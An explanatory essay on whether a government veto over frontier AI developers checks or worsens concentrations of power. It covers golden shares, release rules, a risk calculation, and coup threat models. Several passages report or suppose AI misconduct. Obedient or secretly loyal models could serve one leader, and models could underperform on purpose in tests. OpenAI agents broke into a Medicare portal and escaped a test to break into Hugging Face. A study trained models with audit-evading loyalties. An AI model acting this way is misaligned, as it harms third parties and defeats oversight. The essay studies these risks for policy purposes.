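# Whether a state veto over frontier AI developers checks or enables the concentration of power

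## What a state veto over an AI developer is, and why it is disputed

A state veto is a government's legal right to block specified acts of a company. Such a right over a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence might let a government stop a sale to a foreign buyer or delay the release of a new model. It can come from a special share, a rule on releasing models or an emergency statute. The managers still run the company, and the government can only refuse what they propose.

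Supporters see a veto as a public check on a technology that a few executives now control. Critics worry that a president or prime minister could use it for other purposes. Both groups fear concentrated power, but they disagree about whether executives or political leaders pose the greater danger.

### The developers and the people who control them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. A model is the trained software behind a product such as ChatGPT. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. There are few frontier developers, largely because the work is so expensive. In November 2026 OpenAI raised $11 billion in the first part of a funding round that valued it at about $1.25 trillion. It had wanted $30 billion, according to Arab48's *بمشاركة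 "سوفت بنك" و"إم جي إكس* (2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity at roughly $800 billion.

Control of these companies matters because of what their models can do. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* notes that the first models able to carry out advanced cyberattacks appeared in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* quotes Anthropic's warning to prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic gave cyberattacks and the design of biological weapons as examples of misuse. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in an IPO filing, so the warning is better evidence of what Anthropic thinks possible than of what it thinks likely. Governments are also customers. The Cairo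 Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* relays reports that the US National Security Agency has used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

Very few people decide what happens to these systems. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to describe its ownership in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its planned stock-market listing. One Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder questions. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a company whose members are initially the seven co-founders holds that share. A trust with five financially disinterested trustees elects most of the board. Members of the public who buy Anthropic's shares will have little say in how the company is run, and people who are not shareholders will have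 none except through the law.

### How one share can block a decision

A golden share is a special share, often with little or no economic value, that lets the government that holds it block specified company decisions. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 ordinary shares and one golden share, and its charter (the legal document that sets out how the company makes decisions) requires the golden shareholder's consent to sell its data centres. The government could then block a sale even if every ordinary shareholder supported it.

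> Holders of all 1,000,000 ordinary shares vote to sell the data centres.
> The government withholds its consent, and the company cannot sell.

A golden share makes the government's consent a separate condition that no number of ordinary votes can replace, but only for the decisions on its list. If the charter requires consent for the sale of data centres but not for training a new model, the company may train the model without asking. A veto that rests on a share or a charter clause and covers only the corporate acts listed there is an ownership veto.

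Unlike a golden share, an ordinary stake can be outvoted. The US government bought nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and a shareholder of that size loses if the other 90% vote against it. Anthropic's Class F share differs from both, since a holder with 50.1% of the votes can pass a proposal as well as block one, while a golden shareholder can only block one. Writers on AI policy often blur these distinctions. R Street Institute's *The Siren Song of the Golden Share*, for example, uses "golden share" for partial equity stakes in general. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* contrasts the Intel purchase with the golden share that Washington obtained in US Steel, which gave it a veto but no equity.

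As of early December 2026, no government appears to hold a golden share in an American frontier developer. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly consistent:

- A Wall Street Journal tally, republished in late October as Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, counted 43 federal deals for shares or warrants since the start of President Trump's second term. It describes deals in chips, raw materials and quantum computing and names no AI developer, though it does not name every company either.
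- The share classes in Anthropic's filing belong to the public, the founders, the trust, employees and (largely) strategic partners. None of the descriptions mentions a government holder.
- OpenAI has offered Washington an ordinary 5% stake, which would not be a golden share in any case. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, still treated state ownership of AI companies as a set of proposals on 5 November, and Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* mentioned the OpenAI offer in the same way later that month.
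- MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment group, has put money into OpenAI. Arab48 reports no special rights attached to the investment.

The remaining doubt is about private agreements. A company that is not listed on a stock market does not have to publish its contracts with investors, so one of them could contain a right of refusal that outsiders don't know about.

### State powers that need no share

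A government can have power over an AI developer without holding a golden share. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization rarely begins with a seizure of property, and lists government purchasing, export controls and national-security vetoes among its starting points. Besides shares, the most important sources of state power over a frontier developer are release rules, emergency statutes and exclusion from government contracts.

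A release rule gives the state a release veto, the power to stop or delay the deployment of an AI model. Unlike an ownership veto, which covers what shareholders and directors do with the company, a release veto applies to the product, whoever owns the company. The United States has no general rule that developers must get permission before a release. The executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 asks them to submit advanced models for a 30-day review but does not require it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In the same month, however, the government got the effect of a release veto by using export law, which was written for another purpose. The Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, and the company switched off access to them until officials cleared it to restore service, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US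 government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026).

Emergency statutes give a government powers over whole industries on grounds of defence or crisis. The main American example is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put government contracts ahead of other customers' orders, allocate goods and gather industrial information for national defence. These are mostly powers to command, but they could also work as a veto if the power to allocate goods extends to chips or computing time, because a president could then assign that capacity elsewhere and leave a developer unable to train its next model. American Action Forum's *AI Brought to You by the Feds* lists the act among the legal tools the Trump administration has used to acquire equity in companies, a purpose far from the act's wartime origins.

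Excluding a developer from government contracts is not strictly a veto, because the developer can still legally release any model it likes and sell it to private customers. In the United States, exclusion can take the form of a supply-chain-risk designation. This is a finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from specified government work. An excluded developer loses revenue and standing, and the prospect of that loss may persuade it to do what officials ask.

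That kind of pressure is a form of leverage, which here usually means the ability to get a firm to do something by threatening to withhold consent it needs. For instance, a government with the right to block a merger might allow it only if the company agrees to build a factory, even though the right itself doesn't cover factories. A list of what a government may forbid can therefore understate what it can get firms to do.

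### What counts as a concentration of power

Power concentration is a shift of political, military or economic control to a person or small group whom others can no longer check. Anthropic's founders have a majority of votes in a very valuable company, but courts, regulators, competitors and customers can still constrain them. A president with a veto over that company has gained power too, but judges may be able to review its use and the legislature can change the law. Neither case is a concentration of power in this sense unless those constraints stop working.

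In an executive power grab, a head of government uses public office to escape the courts, the legislature, elections or other limits. This can happen suddenly or through democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts and media, and each step may look lawful on its own.

Advanced AI could make either kind of escape easier. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) sets out three risk factors, all of which start from the observation that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out orders, and that these people sometimes refuse.

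An AI workforce has singular loyalty when it openly obeys one leader, even against the law or the institution it serves. A head of state could push for such systems in the army or the civil service, and could respectably argue that he is the lawful commander. A chief executive could demand them inside a company. If AI systems then replaced the staff, the leader would no longer depend on people who might refuse orders.

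A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group. The system would appear to work for its institution and would pass its tests. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects the most likely source, because an executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models could pass it on to their successors until the military was using models that had it.

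Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. Those people could plan, hack or design weapons better than anyone else, even if the systems had no hidden loyalty to them. Developers might create this situation by keeping a dangerous model from the public, even if they did so for good safety reasons. A government might also create it by blocking a model's release while continuing to use the model itself.

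The argument rests on reasoning and hypothetical scenarios, since nobody has yet carried out such a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that all three factors require AI far more advanced than what existed then. They list leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as likely culprits. A state veto takes some control away from company leaders and gives it to a government whose head is also on that list.

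### The two positions

Supporters of a state veto argue that private individuals already hold a veto over what happens to frontier AI. A few unelected executives decide which systems to build, who may use them and when to release them, and at least one group of founders has arranged to keep a majority of the votes after its company goes public. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) calls the concentration of power, wealth and control among technology oligarchs the most urgent risk that AI poses, though it rejects Senator Sanders' remedy of taking half the stock of the largest firms. A state veto is a more modest remedy. A company would also need the consent of officials who answer to voters and courts before it took certain steps that might be impossible to undo, such as handing its most capable model to a foreign owner. The state would not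 need to run the company or own much of it. The idea of an official check is already familiar to the industry, since Anthropic has itself proposed government testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, as Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) records.

In practice, a president, a minister or someone who works for one decides whether the state refuses consent, and critics object that this person may care more about a company's politics than its safety record. The Cato Institute objects that the American executive can already keep a model off the market without a specific statute, published reasons or a route of appeal, and that a president could use this power against a company whose product he considers "too woke". In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, attacked public ownership of AI firms as a step towards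 "corporate-government fusion" (quoted in Lichtenberg). Kalash warns that such ownership can also favour the company, because a state that owns part of an AI firm may hesitate to investigate it or enforce competition law against it. This would be capture, the use of a public power to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. Critics therefore doubt that a veto will stay within its written limits, and would prefer general laws that bind every developer and that independent courts can enforce against the government as well.

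## The case that a veto checks private control of advanced AI

The argument for a state veto begins with the people who now decide without one. It runs roughly like this:

1. A few executives decide which advanced AI systems their companies build and who may use them.
2. Voters cannot remove those executives.
3. The executives can withdraw any safety promise that no law obliges them to keep.
4. A public body therefore needs a legal right to refuse.

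The claims about executives are factual, and a good deal of evidence on each emerged in 2026. The conclusion is an inference, and a reader could accept all the premises and still prefer a different remedy.

### What executives decide, and what voters can do about it

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November until January at the earliest. Pretraining is the first long stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work and was starting a trial in which researchers wait 14 days before using a new top-level model to help build a stronger one. Amodei said the delay was meant to better protect the model's weights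 (the learned numbers that make it work) and better control its behaviour. No law required the delay and no official approved it, so Anthropic could have started on time.

OpenAI also decided on its own to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, also from 30 November, co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that they increasingly make consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Amodei told CBS in September that it had always been very strange for a private company to build this technology. He added that he would accept some kind of joint governance by democratic governments, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). Executives who want public trust have reasons to sound modest, so these remarks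 prove little about their motives, but they do confirm that private companies are making the decisions.

Executives' control is temporary, though. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model in July, eleven days after launching it. Anyone with enough hardware can now run a copy. So an executive who decides what one company builds cannot control for very long what everyone else has. The claim about executives is strongest in the months when only a developer's own staff can use its newest model.

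Voters cannot dismiss Amodei or Altman. In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the trust that elects most of Anthropic's board as a form of accountability that private companies usually lack, but the public does not choose the trustees either.

Voters choose legislators, who can bind companies. California and New York have passed laws that make developers disclose their safety practices. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats, whose leaders have backed AI legislation, take control of both houses of Congress in January. But the record so far is discouraging. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international measures up to June 2026 by CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding state bills had failed and that the modest ones that became law resembled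 existing industry practice.

### Promises that a company can take back

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's own set of rules for the safeguards its more capable models need. In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. According to News Anyway, the new version added safety roadmaps with detailed goals and reports that quantify the risk from Anthropic's deployed models. It also removed a pledge to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate, a change Anthropic could make without anyone's permission. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

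In a footnote to his June essay, Amodei argues for keeping such rules flexible because a company facing a fixed list of requirements may spend 95% of its compliance effort on items that matter very little, while the list omits some of the largest risks. A company can correct its own policy far more easily than a legislature can correct a statute. This is a fair point about a young technology, but the same flexibility lets a company weaken its promises, and the company itself decides whether a change is an improvement.

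In November, nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, Anthropic held back a training run anyway, so a developer can show restraint without having promised it. Amodei does not treat this restraint as a substitute for law. In a passage that Portfolio quotes, he argues that only legislation can get general compliance, because a single company that refuses to go along can defeat a voluntary arrangement.

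A company can also weaken a promise without formally withdrawing it. In September Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a developer with roughly an employee's access, and OpenAI said it would do the same. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that neither company is giving evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. This is one blogger's judgement, and he still considers the partial access a good thing.

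The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading technology executives signed on 29 September, is the clearest example of an unenforceable promise. It encourages companies to set up internal controls during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions by AI systems and hire an outside auditor. An independent committee is supposed to receive the auditor's reports. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that, according to Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, this committee is each company's own board. No public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. The signatories called the commitment "morally binding", and the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of consequences for breaking it but did not say what they would be.

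Görgen is a hostile source on the accord. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, mentions it more warmly, as a document that advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. The two accounts are compatible, since a recommendation can be good without being binding. The accord is still awkward evidence for supporters of a veto. It confirms that voluntary promises lack force, but the president who would probably control a federal veto signed it without asking for the power to refuse, and a veto does little if its holder would rather not use it.

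### Why a right to refuse, and not some other rule

If companies can abandon their promises, the natural remedy is a binding rule, and a veto is only one option. OpenAI proposed another in June, a federal framework that would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate advanced models before release. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the evaluator could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The plan would then rely largely on making developers liable for severe harm they caused. Khan finds that OpenAI states this principle but leaves others to write a workable legal standard.

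Unlike liability, a veto can stop a harmful release before it happens. A court can order compensation afterward, but it cannot recall copies of a model's weights from strangers' computers, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. This supports a state's right to veto irreversible steps. It gives much less support to a general veto, because fines and lawsuits can deal with mistakes that a company can correct.

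A flat prohibition would also act in advance. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. Such a ban would leave officials less to decide in each case, so a president would have less discretion to trade or misuse. But someone would still have to decide which systems count as superintelligent.

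### What Anthropic and its chief executive propose

The most detailed requests for state blocking power come from a company that would be subject to it. Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework* in June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of computing) and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A government agency could act against such a developer if it found one of four faults:

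- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or independent evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not disinterested.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrected the fault. In extreme cases it could seek restrictions on a model already in use. Anthropic adds several possible limits, which legislators could combine. One would require the agency to file a lawsuit instead of imposing the remedy itself, with temporary orders available when catastrophe was imminent. Another would let the agency act only on the listed faults, not on its own view of the risk. With both limits, the agency's power would be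 closer to a right to ask a court to block a deployment than to a veto.

Amodei's essay of 30 November goes much further. Its five principles, detailed by Mynavi News, are compulsory risk assessment, testing and audit, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build its successor, and safety standards that rise with a model's capability. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to society, the authorities could stop its training, its use inside the company and its public release. The waiting period would last about 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend it. It is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. Portfolio explains that the fifth principle would let officials halt training or deployment because safeguards were missing, even if they had identified no immediate danger.

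Extending the veto to training and internal use matters a great deal for private power, because a block on public release alone would leave the developer's own staff with exclusive access to the newest model. Under Amodei's November version, officials could block the model before that happened. But this would give them more discretion, since they would have to judge whether safeguards were good enough before anything had gone wrong.

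These proposals also do not match the argument about unaccountable executives. Anthropic's June framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems and automated research that could worsen those dangers. It does not list a developer's own leaders using AI to gain power. Some provisions would help indirectly, such as protection for whistleblowers and a security programme that guards against insiders. But an agency that could act only on the four listed risks might have no grounds to stop an executive whose plan involved none of them. An ownership veto would also have difficulty stopping misuse inside a firm if that misuse required no corporate vote.

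### Public ownership as the alternative

Other critics of private control want to replace the owners. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that if the two companies fail, the government should take them over and divide them. They think the companies may never become sustainably profitable, because models lose their value within months and cheaper rivals are close behind. Under the proposal, the companies' research would go to public bodies similar to the national laboratories, overseen by Congress, and their computing operations would run like a public utility. Schneier and Sanders expect the resulting models to be more open and to serve the public instead of shareholders.

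*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for state ownership without waiting for a market failure. Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and does not trust the few oligarchs who control it. He also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic is promoting, under which regulators would block a model that risked more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to kill up to 50 people, but a threshold for blocking a release does not exempt smaller harms from the law, and Amodei wants developers to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Ackerman's objection is stronger if he means that a veto with a high threshold leaves most harms for the courts to address afterwards.

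Public ownership concentrates power by removing the separate consent that a veto requires, since one institution then makes the whole decision. Schneier and Sanders rely on Congress to supervise that institution, but most existing national laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, whose head the president appoints and can dismiss. Their plan would therefore need unusually strong protection against White House interference, especially under a president inclined to misuse the laboratories.

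### Competition as a counterweight

Opponents of state control think that competition from rivals already checks AI developers' power, as a veto would. Adam Thierer makes the economic case in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejects both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He argues that companies find out which ideas work by trying them in the market. Once the state is a co-owner, in his view, officials have to choose which firms to support and which technical solutions to pursue, and they will tend to protect their choices.

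This objection is strong against Ackerman but weaker against a limited veto, because an agency that may refuse a release on four listed grounds does not have to pick a favourite company or a technical method. Thierer himself accepts that generally applicable regulation is better than ownership. The remaining disagreement is about how much judgement a rule can leave to officials before it becomes the political management he fears, and Amodei's November proposal leaves them quite a lot.

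Altman and Brockman apply the competition argument directly to power, writing that commercial competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". They want many companies to succeed rather than one. If one chief executive uses a model for his own ends, customers can leave, and other developers' models can help to expose or resist him. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman made a related point in September, when he warned against letting a single laboratory or a single country accumulate too much power.

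However, competition protects people who can switch suppliers, not third parties such as patients whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack. Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Altman and Brockman partly concede this, asking for shared standards so that more cautious developers don't fall behind. They also propose that no developer should pass certain capability thresholds without demonstrating adequate safeguards. But their statement doesn't name a body to judge whether the safeguards are adequate or give one the power to refuse, a gap that a veto is meant to fill.

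Freedom Bunker reports a complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave but says nothing about how to make the officials who could switch it off behave. This is unfair to Amodei's wider position. In his June essay he asks for protection against political favouritism and argues that society cannot safely entrust AI entirely to either governments or companies. But Le Pogam is right that the regulator becomes a new point of failure, and any case for a veto has to account for that risk.

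### The second-lock calculation

A veto works like a second lock on a door. A developer's leaders have one key and the government has the other, and certain steps need both. The second key makes private misuse harder, but it also gives its holder a new power to abuse. Whether the door is safer overall depends on three quantities:

- *a* is the chance, over some period, that the developer's leaders attempt misuse.
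- *b* is the share of those attempts that the veto stops.
- *g* is the added chance that the veto's holder abuses it.

Assume for simplicity that every attempt succeeds unless the veto stops it, and that abuse by either side does equal damage. Without a veto the risk is *a*. With one, the private risk falls to *a* × (1 − *b*), and the holder adds *g*. When the two risks are small and separate, their sum is close to the true total:

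> Risk without a veto = *a*
> Risk with a veto ≈ *a* × (1 − *b*) + *g*

The second figure is lower than the first only if *a* × *b* is greater than *g*, which means the misuse the veto prevents has to exceed the abuse it makes possible. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these quantities for a real developer or government.

| | Weak veto (*b* = 25%) | Strong veto (*b* = 75%) |
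|---|---|---|
| Chance of attempted private misuse (*a*) | 4% | 4% |
| Misuse that the veto prevents (*a* × *b*) | 1% | 3% |
| Private misuse that remains | 3% | 1% |
| Added abuse by the holder (*g*) | 2% | 2% |
| Total risk with the veto | 5% | 3% |

The weak veto raises the total from 4% to 5%, and the strong one lowers it to 3%. The two effects cancel when the veto stops half of all attempts. (Adding the risks counts twice the small chance that both kinds of abuse occur, but with these numbers the error is at most 0.06 of a percentage point.)

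Much of the public disagreement is about the values of *a* and *g*. Someone who trusts companies will choose a low *a*, and someone who distrusts the president will choose a high *g*. Severity can matter as much as probability. A government has police and an army, so its abuse might do more damage than a company's. If it did twice as much, and *a* were 4% and *g* 2%, a veto that stopped every company attempt would prevent only as much expected damage as it added.

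Legal limits on the veto change *b* and *g* together. Suppose strict grounds and court review cut *g* from 2% to 0.5%, but also leave the agency able to stop only a quarter of attempts. The total is then 3.5%, better than with no veto and slightly worse than with the strong veto in the table. A weak veto can therefore be worth having if it is hard enough to abuse. Fist, Khan and colleagues apply a similar test in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which advises against any new regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

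### When the holder and the developer collude

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the developer and the government are separate actors. If a president and a chief executive plan the misuse together, the company proposes the step and the president consents. The veto is still legally intact but stops nothing, so *b* is zero and *a* × *b* cannot exceed any positive *g*. With the numbers in the table, total risk would be 6%, compared with 4% without a veto.

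Partial collusion also weakens the veto. If the holder is a partner in one third of attempts and a strong veto stops 75% of the others, it stops only half of all attempts, which is the break-even point. If the holder joins more than a third of attempts, the veto makes matters worse. The veto may even encourage such partnerships, because leaders who need an official's consent have a reason to offer that official something in return.

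The court review Anthropic describes is a poor defence against a corrupt consent. It protects a company from a wrongful refusal, since the agency has to persuade a judge before it can block anything. But if a compromised agency chooses not to sue, no judge hears the case. Protection against a corrupt consent has to come from people the president does not control. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked for something like this in September, when he backed a slowdown on condition that no handful of entities could control the mechanism, as Infobae reports. Amodei's demands that federal law leave states free to regulate more strictly, and that injured parties keep their right to sue, would also help, because a state attorney general or a private plaintiff could still bring a case after the president had given consent.

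## What an ownership veto cannot stop inside a developer

An ownership veto covers only a specified list of corporate acts, so even an honest government cannot use it to stop a chief executive who misuses the company's AI without proposing one of those acts. The veto does not cover most decisions about how a developer builds and uses its models, because managers make them without consulting shareholders.

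A veto also tends to preserve the existing arrangement. Suppose the charter lets the government veto the appointment of a new chief executive. The government could block a successor, but it could not dismiss the incumbent. If the incumbent were the danger, the veto might even help to keep him in the job.

### A chief executive's path to power

Forethought describes how the head of a developer could gain power in three stages. He would start with an obedient AI workforce, then make models secretly loyal to him, and then have those models used in institutions such as the army. The effect of an ownership veto at each stage depends on whether he needs shareholders' consent, whether the government would know what he was doing, and whether it could act in time.

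Replacing staff is an ordinary management decision, so it needs no government consent. In Forethought's example, a developer builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want the system to refuse unethical orders, but management argues that this would harm productivity, so the finished system carries out any legal order. A government might notice the job losses, but it would be much less likely to learn which orders the system accepts. If the replacement happened gradually, there would be no obvious time to intervene.

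Making later models secretly loyal needs no consent either, because it is a change to their training. Forethought judged in 2025 that building such a loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult because it would take a great deal of technical work. An obedient AI workforce could do that work without human witnesses. The new model could also deliberately underperform when outsiders tested its abilities. The government could still act if it found out, preferably before the model had helped to build its successors.

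The government has its best chance to intervene when the company offers a model to a public institution, because an army or a ministry can decline to buy. But it has that power as a customer and does not need a golden share to use it. Forethought warns that checks at this point may come too late. A secretly loyal model could try hard to pass the army's tests, and a developer far ahead of everyone else might be the only organisation able to examine its own products. Banks, hospitals and newspapers could also buy the same model without asking the government.

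A chief executive could also skip many of these steps by using the best models himself. Forethought expects developers to restrict employees' access as models become more dangerous, but the person in charge may be able to insist on an unrestricted, unmonitored version. He could justify this by citing his productivity or the company's legal liability. He could also direct more computing power to his own projects.

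Nobody is known to have done this, and the nearest real example is much milder. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, mentions a publicly available frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This may not have been deliberate, but a model can evidently come to favour one person without a shareholder vote.

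### Which decisions need consent

The table assumes a charter that requires the government's consent for mergers, relocation abroad and sales of large blocks of shares. It does not cover any powers the government has under other laws.

| Act | Does it need consent? | Would the government know beforehand? | Could it act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger with another company | Yes | Yes, because the company has to ask | Yes |
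| Relocation of the company abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes, though key staff could leave anyway |
| Sale of a large block of shares | Yes | Yes, unless the buyer hides behind another owner | Usually |
| Internal deployment of a new model | No | Only if someone inside reports it | Rarely, because use can begin at once |
| Use of computing power | No | It might know the total but not the purpose | Rarely |
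| Chief executive's access to unrestricted models | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| Changes to training | No | Probably not | Only if someone finds them before the model spreads |

Mergers, relocations and share sales involve contracts, outside parties and a date on which they take legal effect. A court can void such a deal. Giving an employee a new model to work with has none of these features, and a government can't cancel a contract to undo what the model has already done.

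In the second-lock calculation, an ownership veto that covers a fifth of the routes to misuse stops at most a fifth of attempts, assuming attempts are spread evenly across all routes. The true share would probably be lower, because a careful wrongdoer would choose a route that doesn't need the state's consent.

The power to block mergers still has some value. Forethought considers a coup significantly more likely if only one organisation is building frontier AI. A government that stopped two leading developers from merging would help prevent this, even though it could not supervise either of them. Competition law may already allow it to block such a merger without a golden share.

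### When a formal right fails

The events at OpenAI in November 2023 show that even the right to dismiss a chief executive may not be enough. On 17 November the nonprofit board that controlled the company removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then offered jobs to Altman and colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Within five days OpenAI announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had removed him gave up their seats.

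The board lost because the company's value depended on employees and investors who could take their skills and money elsewhere. Nobody had shown that the board lacked the authority to dismiss him. A government with a golden share would have a narrower right than the board had.

Unlike the board, a government can enforce a refusal through the courts, so it can stop a merger however many employees sign a letter against it. But it cannot make those employees stay. If it used its veto against a popular chief executive, the staff it hoped to keep in the country might leave for a competitor.

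In 2023 Altman also needed hundreds of people to take his side. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce would not need that support, and directors who dismissed him would have to get control of the AI systems as well as win the legal argument.

### The Medicare intrusion

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, which had been searching for information about medical spending. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the intrusion in August and told the government on 10 September. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* summarises, give a more detailed timeline:

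- 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia): the agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident during a review of billions of agent runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an address that the public uses to report security problems.
- 11 September: government staff read the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
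- 15 September: they confirm the weakness and take the portal offline.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office learns of the incident.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and officials rated the impact as low. But twelve weeks passed between the intrusion and the email, and for nearly eight of them OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. A golden share would have made no difference, because the company had proposed nothing that needed consent, and neither its managers nor the government knew there was anything to stop.

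At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the intrusion might not have come to light if the company had not reported it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, and had by then notified more than 100 organisations. A government without access to those records would have had little chance of finding the incidents itself.

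This was an accident, and OpenAI eventually reported it. A chief executive who wanted to hide something would presumably not report it at all. But the delay was avoidable. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors training runs in real time, which had allowed it to alert the New South Wales government to another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Better monitoring made earlier reporting possible without giving any government a right to refuse.

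Australia is also not OpenAI's home country. An American government might expect to hear sooner, but existing law does not guarantee it. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) explains that the incident did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53. The law defines a reportable incident narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

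### Audits for hidden loyalties

A secret loyalty would be harder to find than an intrusion, because the model might behave normally until its hidden beneficiary needed it. Auditors can look for one by questioning the model (a black-box audit), examining its internal workings (a white-box audit), or inspecting its training data.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with a known loyalty to see whether auditors could detect it. They trained each of three sizes of an existing open model to favour one politician. If a user had extreme views that would benefit that politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them. Otherwise it behaved like a normal assistant. The trained models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations designed to bring it out, and in no more than 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

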